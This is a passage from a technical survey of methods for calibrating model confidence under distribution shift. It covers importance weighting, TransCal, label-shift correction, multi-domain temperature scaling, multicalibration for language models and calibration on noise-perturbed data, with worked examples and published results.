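Clipping keeps a few examples with huge weights from determining the whole fit, but introduces some bias. In the example, capping the weights at 2 would raise the effective sample size from 43 to 52, but would also shift the weighted accuracy from 60% to 63%.

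### Results with known and estimated weights

Pampari and Ermon first tested weighting with weights they knew exactly. They took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and changed the proportions of the two classes between source and target. For one pair that went from 1:4 to 4:1, the target ECE was 0.134 without correction and 0.124 after ordinary temperature scaling. Weighted temperature scaling reduced it to 0.030, close to the 0.027 they got by fitting on target labels. (A change in class proportions is a label shift. It is also a covariate shift if each image determines its class, which is roughly true of clear photographs.)

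Adding enough random noise to the weights made the weighted calibrator worse than no calibrator. With very few labelled examples, it could also become worse than the unweighted calibrator.

Natural shifts required estimating the weights, and the benefit depended on the calibrator. Office-Home contains images of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs, giving 12 source–target pairs. Averaged over these pairs, weighting reduced the ECE of Platt scaling from 0.134 to 0.088. For temperature scaling, the average was 0.096 without weights and 0.098 with them, and weighting helped on only six of the 12 pairs. The 65-class version of Platt scaling has many more parameters than temperature scaling, so it had probably fitted the source more closely, leaving more error for weighting to correct.

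*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) gives an upper bound on target calibration error in which the domain classifier's squared error is multiplied by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. If U is 9, this factor is 10,000. Park and colleagues therefore recalibrated the classifier's probabilities with temperature scaling before computing the weights.

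They also tried feature alignment, training an additional feature layer that helps predict the label but makes source and target inputs hard to tell apart. They then computed the weights from these features. The table gives the target ECE for some of their transfers, averaged over ten runs. MNIST and USPS are sets of handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and the last row shows a transfer from camera photographs of office objects to Amazon product images.

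| Transfer | No correction | Temperature scaling | Weighting only | Alignment and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| MNIST to USPS | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 33.9% | 28.6% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| Camera to Amazon | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

Weighting alone worked very well from USPS to MNIST, but it increased the error on two of the other digit transfers and did almost nothing for the office objects. Alignment alone already gave an error of 21.4% on the office objects, and adding weights barely changed it. The results also varied a lot between runs. The 8.6% error for MNIST to SVHN has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, although the data and the original classifier were the same each time. Park and colleagues attribute this to the domain classifier. Most MNIST images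 got weights near zero, so the fit depended on a few relevant images whose weights changed from run to run.

### TransCal

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, found that adapting a model to the target with unlabelled data tends to raise its accuracy but worsen its calibration. Their method, TransCal, recalibrates the adapted model with the temperature that minimises a weighted ECE, and has two additional parts to deal with unreliable weights.

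To reduce bias, TransCal raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1 and fits λ together with T. A λ of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a λ of 0 makes them all equal. In the two-topic example, λ = 0.5 turns 1/3 and 3 into 0.58 and 1.73. The effective sample size rises from 43 to 75, but after normalisation the weighted accuracy is 70%, halfway between the target and source accuracies.

Wang and colleagues call this bias reduction because smaller weights tighten a bound on the error that misestimated weights can cause. When the weights are right, as they are here, raising them to the power λ adds bias. I expect fitting λ to be a weak point too, since the estimated error isn't enough to determine the right value.

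In the example, the estimated error is zero both at λ = 0 with T = 1 and at λ = 1 with T = 3.4, but only T = 3.4 is right for the target.

To reduce variance, TransCal uses control variates, which are quantities that vary together with the estimate and have a known mean. The true weights average exactly 1 over the source distribution. If they average 1.2 in a particular sample, that sample happens to contain too many target-like examples, and one can subtract the part of the estimated error that this explains:

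corrected estimate = estimate − [Cov(estimate, weight) / Var(weight)] · (average weight − 1)

A further adjustment of the same kind uses the share of correct predictions, which should equal the average confidence if the model is calibrated on the source. When λ is below 1, the adjustment for the weights is only approximate because the weights average less than 1 (0.87 in the example with λ = 0.5).

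On nine Office-Home transfers with one adapted model, the average ECE was 26.8% before correction, 19.8% with the method of Park and colleagues, 16.8% with ordinary temperature scaling and 13.5% with TransCal. Using target labels reduced it to 6.2%. Removing the control variates from TransCal raised its ECE to 18.6%, worse than ordinary temperature scaling, while removing the power λ raised it only to 14.5%, so most of the gain came from the control variates.

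Wang and colleagues also tested TransCal on sentiment classifiers for Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Across the 12 transfers between these categories, its ECE averaged 5.9%, compared with 9.2% for temperature scaling, which it beat on ten of the 12, and 2.2% for calibration with target labels. Reviews of different products share much of their vocabulary, which makes overlap more plausible than between, say, arithmetic and summarization.

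### Matching accuracy instead of inputs

Weighting makes the entire source distribution resemble the target, which is more than calibration requires. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which the input x follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at −0.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The score and the probability of a positive label depend only on how far x is from zero. Inputs with the same score therefore have the same probability of a positive label in both domains, and the calibration map fitted on the source needs no change. The exact weights are eˣ, and the mean of their squares over the source is e ≈ 2.72, so weighting would reduce 100 labelled examples to an effective sample size of about 37 without improving calibration.

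Their alternative compares estimated accuracy at each score. They add a second output layer to the classifier and train it on source labels to estimate the probability of each class given the input. They then sort source and target inputs into bins of similar confidence and calculate

L = Σⱼ vⱼ · ‖average estimate for source inputs in bin j − average estimate for target inputs in bin j‖

where vⱼ is the share of target inputs in bin j. The classifier's training objective combines this loss with the usual classification loss.

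In the two-topic example, an accurate second layer would output 0.9 for topic A and 0.5 for topic B. Its outputs in the 0.8 bin would average 0.8 on the source and 0.6 on the target, giving a loss of 0.2. If training moves the scores to 0.9 for topic A and 0.5 for topic B, the loss is zero and the scores are correct in both domains.

This avoids density ratios, but the second layer is trained without target labels, so its estimates on target inputs are extrapolations. Dong and colleagues prove that estimating the loss takes about as many examples as estimating ECE, a number that grows in proportion to the number of bins and the inverse square of the permitted error. Their bound has no term for errors in the second layer's estimates. The method also retrains the classifier instead of fitting a small calibration function afterwards, so it can't be applied to a model that is only available through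 an API.

The new loss was compared with other methods on three digit sets, with two as the source and the third as the target. With house numbers as the target, LeNet-5, a small network, had an ECE of 61.9% without correction, 61.3% with temperature scaling, 63.7% with TransCal and 21.5% with the new loss. With MNIST as the target, the figures were 27.3%, 27.7%, 26.9% and 8.5%. TransCal's poor results come from a paper that proposes a competing method, but they are consistent with the mixed results of weighting on digits. The new loss did much better, but its error on house numbers was still large compared with the 1.0% from fitting on target labels.

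### How weighting fails

Reweighting fails most obviously when the source and target lack overlap, meaning that the source has no examples from part of the target domain. Suppose the source in the two-topic example has no questions on topic B. The weighted accuracy is then 90% whatever the weights, because all the labels come from topic A, but the true target accuracy is still 60%. A better estimate of the density ratio can't help, since there are no labels on topic B to reweight.

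Weights can also be unbounded when overlap holds. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a source uniform between 0 and 1 and a target with density −ln x, where the weight grows without limit as x approaches 0. This case is fairly harmless because the average squared weight is 2, so weighting roughly halves the effective sample size. The problem is much worse if both domains are normal with the same mean and the target has more than twice the variance of the source. The average squared weight is then infinite, and a handful of extreme examples can dominate the fit even in a very large sample.

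Liu and colleagues propose first estimating the ratio of the target density to a mixture of the source and target densities, which is bounded. With an equal mixture, this relative ratio can't exceed 2, and ordinary weights of 1/3 and 3 become 0.5 and 1.5. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary weight. Their guarantees are for regression and assume that the weights, raised to some power greater than 2, have a finite average, which excludes the normal example.

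A misspecified domain classifier gives wrong weights even when the source and target domains overlap well. In the two-topic example, if the classifier is overconfident and outputs 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.25 and 0.75, the weights become 1/9 and 9, and the weighted accuracy falls to 51%. If the classifier's only input is the confidence score, all answers with a score of 0.8 get the same weight, and the estimate stays at 80%.

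A detailed representation of the text may let the classifier separate the domains perfectly, leaving no overlap, even if the questions have a lot in common in the respects that affect accuracy. Feature alignment removes such differences, but it can also remove differences that affect accuracy. If the features no longer distinguished topic A from topic B, the domains would look identical and all the weights would equal 1, but the calibration map would still be 20 points off. Reweighting requires the features to overlap and answers with the same features and score to be equally accurate in both domains.

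### Why clipped weights can look healthy

The effective sample size often fails to reveal a lack of overlap. Suppose the domain classifier separates 24 source questions perfectly from the target questions, and outputs a target probability of 0.04 for half of the source questions and 0.06 for the other half. Regularisation, which keeps a classifier's coefficients small, tends to produce moderate values like these. The raw weights are 0.042 and 0.064, or 0.79 and 1.21 after dividing by their mean, so the effective sample size is 23 out of 24.

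The effective sample size depends only on how unequal the weights are. If all source questions are about equally unlike the target, their weights are about equal, as they would be if the domains were identical. Clipping makes the weights even more equal. The weighted fit is then almost the same as the unweighted one, and nothing in the normalised weights shows that it failed to adapt. Afrin and Shihab saw this in their study of language-model graders, where a word-count classifier typically separated the tasks perfectly and the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24.

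The domain classifier's AUROC on held-out inputs and the average weight before normalisation are more informative. An AUROC near 1 indicates that the domains barely overlap in the chosen representation, whereas identical domains would give 0.5. The average weight should be close to 1 if overlap holds. Here it is 0.053, which suggests that either the source covers very little of the target or the classifier has overfitted, and the weights are unusable in both cases.

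### Class ratios under label shift

Under label shift, the weights depend only on the label, w(y) = π_t(y) / π_s(y), where π_s and π_t are the class frequencies in the source and target domains. With ten classes, one has to estimate ten numbers instead of a function of the input. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) explains that these ratios can serve as importance weights for retraining or correct a classifier's probabilities directly. The direct correction multiplies each class probability by its ratio and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two classes, correct and incorrect, this is the odds formula for a change in the base rate.

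The overlap requirement also becomes much weaker. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) assumes only that every class has some minimum frequency in the source. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a shift from two equally common classes to a split of 20% and 80%. Even the best possible source classifier was miscalibrated after this shift, and estimated ratios corrected it almost as well as the true ones.

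The standard way to estimate the target class frequencies without labels is an expectation-maximisation (EM) procedure that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002. It starts with the source frequencies as its estimate, uses the estimate to correct the classifier's predicted probabilities for all target examples, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing.

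Suppose half of the source answers have a calibrated score of 0.8 and half have 0.2, so the base rate is 0.5. In the target, 35% of the answers have a score of 0.8 and 65% have 0.2. The average target score is 0.41, which becomes the first estimate of the target base rate. Correcting the scores for a base rate of 0.41 gives an average of 0.35, the next round gives 0.32, and the estimate settles at 0.25. The score of 0.8 then becomes 0.57, and 0.2 becomes 0.08.

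EM is sensitive to errors in the source probabilities. If the predicted probabilities for a class average 0.45 on source data but the class's true frequency is 0.5, EM infers a label shift even on new source data. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) therefore adds a constant for each class to temperature scaling, giving corrected logits z/T + b. Fitting these constants by minimising log loss makes the average predicted probability of each class match its frequency in the calibration data, and EM can start from those frequencies.

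Other work estimates the calibration error itself. Under label shift, the frequency of class y among target inputs with score s is

P_t(y | s) = w(y) · π_s(y) · p_s(s | y) / p_t(s)

The numerator comes from labelled source data and the class ratios, and the denominator comes from unlabelled target data. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) develops an estimator for this setting. LaSCal (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) uses such an estimator to fit a calibrator, choosing the temperature with the lowest estimated calibration error on the target.

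All of these methods depend on the label-shift assumption, which fails if the target questions are harder and the model's scores have fallen accordingly. In the EM example, the accuracy would then be 41%, and the raw scores would need no correction. But the unlabelled scores would be the same as under label shift, so EM would still estimate a base rate of 25% and lower the score of 0.8 to 0.57.

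## Calibrators fitted on several domains at once

Reweighting needs inputs from the target domain and must be repeated for every new target. Someone with labelled data from several source domains can instead fit one calibrator that works on all of them, without using any target data, and hope that it also works on a new domain.

A model that is calibrated on every source domain is guaranteed to be calibrated on any mixture of them. If 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right in each domain, then 80% are right in the mixture, whatever the proportions. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) point this out in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* and then ask what else calibration on many domains can guarantee. Any guarantee beyond mixtures depends on how the new domain relates to the source domains.

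### One temperature for everything, or one for each input

The simplest approach is to pool the labelled data from all domains and fit one temperature. The resulting model can be calibrated on the pooled data yet miscalibrated in every domain. Afrin and Shihab include a pooled variant of this kind in their study of language-model graders.

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, show that a network can be well calibrated on pooled data but poorly calibrated on individual domains. They use ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, which makes 76 domains when the uncorrupted originals are included. For one of their networks, BiT, ECE on the pooled images from 31 domains was only 0.9% before any correction, because errors in opposite directions cancelled. A single temperature therefore had almost nothing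 to fix. ECE measured within each domain and then averaged was 6.9% before temperature scaling and 7.0% after.

The problem is milder in language models. Of the three model sizes in *Chinese Decision*, only the 2-billion-parameter model improved in every domain with a global temperature.

Fitting a separate temperature for each domain solves this if the domain of each question is known and has labelled data. A new domain has no fitted temperature, so the calibrator has to estimate one from the input.

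### Multi-domain temperature scaling

Yu and colleagues do this with a linear regression from the model's features to a temperature:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature Tₖ on the labelled data of each source domain k.
2. Run every source example x through the model and record the output of its second-to-last layer as a feature vector φ(x).
3. Pair each vector with its domain's temperature and choose the coefficients θ that minimise Σₖ Σᵢ (θ · φ(xᵢₖ) − Tₖ)².
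4. For a new input, calculate T(x) = θ · φ(x) and divide the logits by it.

Only the fitting uses domain labels. (Some other methods predict a single temperature for a whole target domain from a batch of its unlabelled inputs.)

Suppose a single feature z measures blur, sharp images (z = 0) need a temperature of 1, and blurred images (z = 1) need a temperature of 2. The linear regression gives T = 1 + z, so a moderately blurred image with z = 0.5 gets a temperature of 1.5, which is probably about right. An image with z = 3 gets a temperature of 4, which the data doesn't support, and an image with z = −1 gets a temperature of 0, which is unusable.

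The method was tested on three image benchmarks. On ImageNet-C, the source domains were the original images and those with corruption severities 1 and 5, and the targets were severities 2 to 4. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells, with four experimental batches as sources and 14 as targets. GLDv2 contains photographs of landmarks, divided into 30 source and 14 target domains. The table gives the ECE within each domain, averaged over domains, for some of the networks. The source columns use images outside the calibration data.

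| Benchmark and network | Source: none | Source: one T | Source: multi-domain | Target: none | Target: one T | Target: multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 7.4% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet-C, BiT | 6.9% | 7.0% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-Base | 4.8% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| RxRx1, ResNeXt-50 | 25.3% | 9.4% | 3.1% | 20.7% | 11.8% | 5.1% |
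| GLDv2, ResNet-50 | 12.6% | 11.6% | 9.9% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

Multi-domain scaling had the lowest average target error for all ten combinations of network and benchmark. It beat the single temperature on more than half of the target domains in each benchmark and was slightly worse on the rest. Replacing the linear regression with more flexible methods changed the target error on RxRx1 by at most 0.3 points.

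The small gain on GLDv2 may be due more to how ECE was measured than to the method. The dataset's smallest domains have about 300 images, and the evaluation used 20 bins. If 300 images were spread evenly over 20 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 8%.

### Consistency-guided temperature scaling

In *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) go back to a single temperature but change the loss used to fit it. They had noticed that image classifiers are overconfident on images whose predictions change a lot when the style or content is altered.

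To alter images, they split the output z of an early layer into two parts. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel describe the style, such as whether the image is a sketch or a photograph. The normalised remainder, c = (z − μ)/σ, describes the content. For two source images i and j of the same class, σⱼcᵢ + μⱼ has the content of i in the style of j, and σᵢcⱼ + μᵢ has the content of j in the style of i. The rest of the network turns both into predictions, and the temperature minimises

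L = log loss + λ₁ · KL(original, changed style) + λ₂ · KL(original, changed content)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two predictions are, and validation data determines λ₁ and λ₂.

A temperature can't change which class a model ranks first, so when two predictions favor different classes, it can bring them closer only by lowering confidence. If a two-class model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.1 after a change of style, the divergence is 1.76. A temperature of 2 lowers the 0.9 to 0.75 and the divergence to 1.19. The two extra terms therefore tend to raise the temperature.

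Choi and colleagues tested this with a small network, ResNet-18, on four image collections with four domains each. They trained and calibrated on three domains and tested on the fourth, the target. The table gives the ECE on the target, averaged over the four choices of target.

| Collection | No correction | One pooled T | Multi-domain | Consistency-guided | One T from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
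| PACS | 9.8% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| VLCS | 16.9% | 14.0% | 13.1% | 12.9% | 8.7% |
| Office-Home | 10.5% | 9.8% | 10.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Digits-DG | 12.6% | 11.1% | 10.9% | 6.5% | 4.7% |

The averages hide large increases in calibration error on easy targets. When the target was photographs in PACS, ECE rose from 1.3% without correction to 8.6% with it, and on the Caltech images in VLCS it rose from 2.3% to 11.3%. The network had been pretrained on photographs, so it needed little correction there, but the method applied a large one. The method in effect assumes that the next domain will be harder than the known ones, which is often true but can't be confirmed from the source data.

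Multi-domain temperature scaling did only about as well as a single pooled temperature in this comparison, a much weaker result than on RxRx1. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, but the result has a plausible explanation. Three source domains provide only three temperatures, and a regression on hundreds of features can fit them without learning a pattern that holds in other domains. The network had also been trained on the same three domains, so their temperatures were probably similar.

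*Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) proposes a method that groups source images into clusters, fits a temperature for each cluster and gives a new image the temperature of the nearest cluster. The method also gained little over pooling in Choi and colleagues' test, with an average ECE of 8.8% on PACS and 9.8% on Office-Home. In the paper's own experiments on scenes from the video game StarCraft II, calibration improved further when the classifier used features trained to be similar across domains.

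### Why calibration on many domains might generalise

Wald and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that a model calibrated on many domains will stay calibrated on new ones. Suppose a model gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital but 95% in another. The model is probably relying on something whose link to illness varies between hospitals, such as technicians' marks on X-rays. If 90% are ill in both hospitals, the model may be relying on signs of the disease itself.

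*On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization* calls a classifier invariant if its accuracy at each score is the same in all source domains. This is the condition for a calibration map to transfer between every pair of those domains. The paper proves that a classifier calibrated in every source domain is invariant. Conversely, if a classifier is invariant, a single calibration map can calibrate it in all the source domains without increasing its squared error in any of them.

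Suppose images of digits are coloured so that the colour indicates the right class 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in a second and 10% in a third. A classifier that uses only colour and always reports a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated in the first domain. It is not calibrated in the second, and no other fixed confidence would match its accuracy in both. A classifier that uses the shape of the digit, is right 75% of the time in every domain and always reports 0.75 is calibrated in the first two domains and remains so in the third.

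With more features, a classifier can combine several unreliable ones so that their errors cancel in the known domains, and ruling this out takes more domains. The main theorem covers linear classifiers whose features are normally distributed within each class. If d of the features are unreliable, a classifier calibrated on more than 2d domains has coefficients of zero for them, and is then calibrated in every domain of the same kind. The domains must also differ from one another in enough independent ways ("general position"), as almost all sets of domains do. A second theorem, for linear regression under covariate shift, requires a similar number of domains.

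The theorems also assume that the domain does not affect the label directly, which excludes a change in the grading rule. They further assume no hidden variables and unlimited data from each domain. Wald and colleagues describe the theorems as motivation rather than a full justification for using the method in practice. For a language model with thousands of features, the required number of domains could be very large. If only 100 of those features were unreliable, the theorem would require more than 200 domains.

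Since a constant score can be calibrated, the practical methods keep an accuracy term. One is a version of isotonic regression that minimises the squared error in the worst source domain instead of the average error across source domains.

This worst-case fit favours whichever domain is harder to predict and can ignore the others. Suppose answers with a score of 0.8 are right 90% of the time in one domain and 50% in another. If the map outputs z for that score, the expected squared errors are 0.09 + (z − 0.9)² and 0.25 + (z − 0.5)². The larger of the two is smallest at z = 0.5, where both equal 0.25. That output matches the second domain's accuracy but is 40 points too low for the first.

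The most effective method fine-tunes the model's top layers with a penalty for calibration error in each source domain. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 37.2% with the worst-case isotonic fit and to 44.2% with fine-tuning. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 71.2% with the worst-case isotonic fit and to 75.8% with fine-tuning. Ordinary isotonic regression on the pooled data did as well as the worst-case fit on the slides. A calibrator can change accuracy here because it can move a score across the 0.5 threshold. These results measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that calibration transfers.

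### Multicalibration

Multicalibration asks for calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. A question can belong to "medicine", "needs high-school knowledge" and "ambiguous" at once. If g(x) is 1 for inputs in group g and 0 otherwise, the requirement is

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, g(X) = 1) = v

for every group g and every score v that the predictor f outputs. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, in work on fairness. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to language models.

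The basic algorithm corrects one combination of group and score at a time:

1. Round all scores to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. For each group and score, calculate the share of examples that have both, multiplied by the squared gap between their accuracy and the score.
3. Take the combination with the largest product and replace its score with its accuracy, rounded to the grid.
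4. Repeat until the calibration error in every group is below a tolerance, which is looser for small groups.

In the two-topic example (a score of 0.8 for both topics, with an accuracy of 90% on A and 50% on B), the products are 0.75 · 0.1² = 0.0075 for A and 0.25 · 0.3² = 0.0225 for B. The algorithm therefore first lowers the score for B to 0.5 and then raises the score for A to 0.9. The Brier score falls by the sum of the two products, from 0.16 to 0.13. Each correction lowers the Brier score (apart from rounding), so the process must stop. With a tolerance of α, it takes fewer than 4/α² rounds.

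The algorithm overfits on finite data because some combinations of group and score level contain very few examples. With 20 non-overlapping groups, ten score levels and 1,000 labelled answers, the average combination has five answers, and an accuracy estimated from five answers has a standard error of about 18 points. Detommaso and colleagues changed the algorithm to correct all scores above or below a cut-off together, use a Platt-style adjustment instead of a constant, and stop when the error on separate validation data no longer falls.

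### Multicalibrated confidence for language models

Text has no ready-made groups, so Detommaso and colleagues created them by either clustering numerical representations of the prompts or asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involves mathematics. They tested four models that are now old and small, including Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-base, on six question-answering datasets.

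Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, Platt-style scaling with no groups reduced the average Brier score from 0.305 to 0.228, and the improved multicalibration algorithm reduced it to 0.225. The basic multicalibration algorithm reduced it only to 0.252, so the harm from overfitting outweighed the benefit of using groups.

Multicalibration's advantage was clearer within subjects. It had a lower calibration error than Platt-style scaling in all 16 broad MMLU topics measured, none of which the algorithm had used as groups, though the difference was often slight. In the "security" topic, which combines computer and national security questions, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.149 before correction, 0.038 after scaling and 0.024 after multicalibration. Even after multicalibration, confidence typically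 differed from accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that confidence can look well calibrated across a topic but be far off for some groups of answers within it. They calibrated confidence in the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning. Among computer-security answers with a confidence of 70–80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the rest.

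Adding groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim, reduced the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% on four datasets compared with topic groups alone. Groups based only on the reasoning also improved calibration within topics, although the algorithm never used the topics. Such groups could be useful in a new domain, because the reasoning can still be classified when a question's topic fits no known group. The experiments don't test this directly, since the held-out questions come from the same benchmarks.

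### What multicalibration promises for a new domain

If the proportions of the two topics are reversed in the target domain, the multicalibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.5 are still correct, unlike the single score of 0.8. Applying the multicalibrated scores requires no target data, as long as someone can tell which groups a new question belongs to.

The general argument uses the density ratio w(x). Suppose it can be written as a weighted sum of the groups, w(x) = Σ_g c_g · g(x). In the example, the coefficients are 1/3 for topic A and 3 for topic B. Under covariate shift, the error on the target at score v is then

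E_source[w(X) · 1{f(X) = v} · (Y − v)] = Σ_g c_g · E_source[g(X) · 1{f(X) = v} · (Y − v)] = 0

where 1{f(X) = v} is 1 if the score is v and 0 otherwise. Every term in the sum is zero because the scores are calibrated in every group. Nobody has to estimate the weights, and one fit serves every target that is a reweighting of the groups.

If the groups can't reproduce the density ratio exactly, the target ECE is at most the average absolute value of the part they miss, taken over the source. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) extend an earlier result of this kind by Kim and colleagues (2022) to weaker assumptions and several source domains. They also conclude that the benefit depends on how well the functions used for calibration can represent the density ratio.

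Calibration by group can therefore fail when the mix of answers within a group changes. In the computer-security example, the two accuracies imply that about 39% of the answers came from reasoning that considered several options. If that share rose to 80% in a new domain, accuracy would fall to about 58% while confidence stayed near 76%. Grouping by topic would not correct this error, but adding a group for that kind of reasoning would.

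The argument fails completely under conditional shift, because source accuracies no longer apply to the target. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory by defining groups by inputs and outcomes together, and proves that multicalibration for such groups is equivalent to a form of invariance much like the one Wald and colleagues study. This helps only if the relation the predictor uses stays the same in the new domain. Detommaso and colleagues limit their guarantee to prompts distributed like the calibration set.

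### How many domains, and how different

Yu and colleagues derive a bound on a calibrator's error in a new domain, measured as its average distance from the best map for that domain. The bound adds up four terms:

- the calibrator's average error on the source domains, weighted to resemble the target
- half the distance between the target inputs and the closest mixture of source inputs
- the combined error of the best single map for that mixture and the target
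- a sampling term that shrinks with more domains and more data

Unlabelled target inputs can be used to estimate the distance, but the third term depends on target labels. A new domain may therefore need a different recalibration map even if its inputs look like a mixture of inputs from the known domains.

The main ImageNet-C test was favourable in this respect, because the target severities of 2 to 4 lie between the source severities of 1 and 5. In a harder test with the same kinds of corruption, the group calibrated on severities 1 to 4 and used severity 5 as the target, one level beyond the source range. Multi-domain scaling still helped three of the four networks. For ResNet-50, it reduced ECE from 11.5% to 5.9%, compared with 8.0% for a single temperature. For EfficientNet, it raised ECE from 6.4% to 8.3%, and the single temperature raised it to 10.5%. The single temperature was worse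 than no correction on three of the four networks.

The number of source domains matters less than whether they differ from each other in the way the target differs from them. Four source batches were enough for a large improvement on RxRx1, where the new batches come from the same kind of experiment, but the same method needed more than three domains on PACS, where the target can be sketches while the sources are photographs, paintings and cartoons.

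*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) trains a calibrator on many datasets and language models, for classification tasks with labelled examples in the prompt. It describes each pairing of model and dataset by its mean confidence and accuracy at each number of examples, then plots all the pairings to check whether the unseen ones fall among those used for training. This captures the relation between confidence and accuracy that matters for calibration, which a comparison of inputs can miss, but computing the accuracies requires target labels.

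Some developers restrict the correction. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which describes open models for making decisions, found that temperatures fitted on a separate calibration set did not always transfer to its test benchmark. It therefore replaces every fitted temperature below 1 with 1, so that calibration can lower confidence but never raise it. This guards against added overconfidence on a harder target, but it leaves underconfident models uncorrected.

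Anyone with several labelled domains can also leave each one out in turn, fit the calibrator on the others and measure its error on the one left out. The spread of these errors is more useful than their average. On PACS, consistency-guided scaling had an average error of 4.3%, but the four errors were 2.4%, 3.1%, 3.2% and 8.6%. The largest came from the only domain where the raw scores were already nearly right.

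## Calibrators fitted on artificially perturbed data

Someone with labelled data from a single domain and no target data can still imitate a shift by perturbing the labelled validation examples and keeping their labels. They then fit the calibrator on the perturbed copies. The fitted map transfers if answers with the same confidence score are right equally often in the perturbed data and in the target, even if the perturbed examples don't look like the target.

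### Noise at ten strengths

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, did this for image classifiers by adding random noise to every pixel. They chose the strength of the noise by its effect on accuracy:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the clean validation images. The lower limit is chance accuracy, which is 1 divided by the number of classes.
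2. Place ten evenly spaced accuracy levels between these limits, including both ends.
3. For each level, search for the variance of Gaussian noise at which the model's accuracy falls to that level.
4. Pool the ten copies of the validation set, with their original labels, and fit any calibrator on the pool.

For a ten-class model with 91% accuracy on clean images, the accuracy levels are 10%, 19%, 28% and so on up to 91%. The average accuracy in the pool is 50.5%, so the calibrator is fitted on data on which the model is wrong about half the time.

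The group argues that a real shift is roughly Gaussian because it is the sum of many random changes. The argument is loose, because rotating a photograph moves all its pixels together rather than adding independent noise to each one. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

They tested four networks on rotated, sheared, shifted and zoomed CIFAR-10 images, and seven networks on ImageNet photographs with corruptions such as blur, fog and several kinds of pixel noise. The table gives the ECE averaged over the networks in each group.

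| Test | No correction | Temperature, clean data | Temperature, noisy data | Isotonic, clean data | Isotonic, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 15.9% | 9.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet | 11.3% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 13.9% | 4.9% |

Isotonic regression improved for all 11 networks. Temperature scaling gained less on ImageNet, and noisy calibration data raised its error on VGG19, an older network, from 4.5% to 9.3%.

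Isotonic regression does less well on proper losses than on ECE. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, isotonic regression fitted on noisy data had a lower ECE than temperature scaling fitted on clean data (3.7% against 4.9%), but its log loss was higher (2.93 against 2.65) and the Brier scores were almost equal. Isotonic regression can give the correct class a probability near zero, which log loss penalises heavily.

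### What it costs in the source domain

When temperature scaling was fitted on noisy data, calibration on clean ImageNet images was about as bad as with no correction. Isotonic regression did not have this problem. Tomani and colleagues attribute the difference to flexibility, since temperature scaling applies the same temperature to clean and badly degraded images. An isotonic map can adjust high and low scores differently, which helps if noisy images mostly get low scores.

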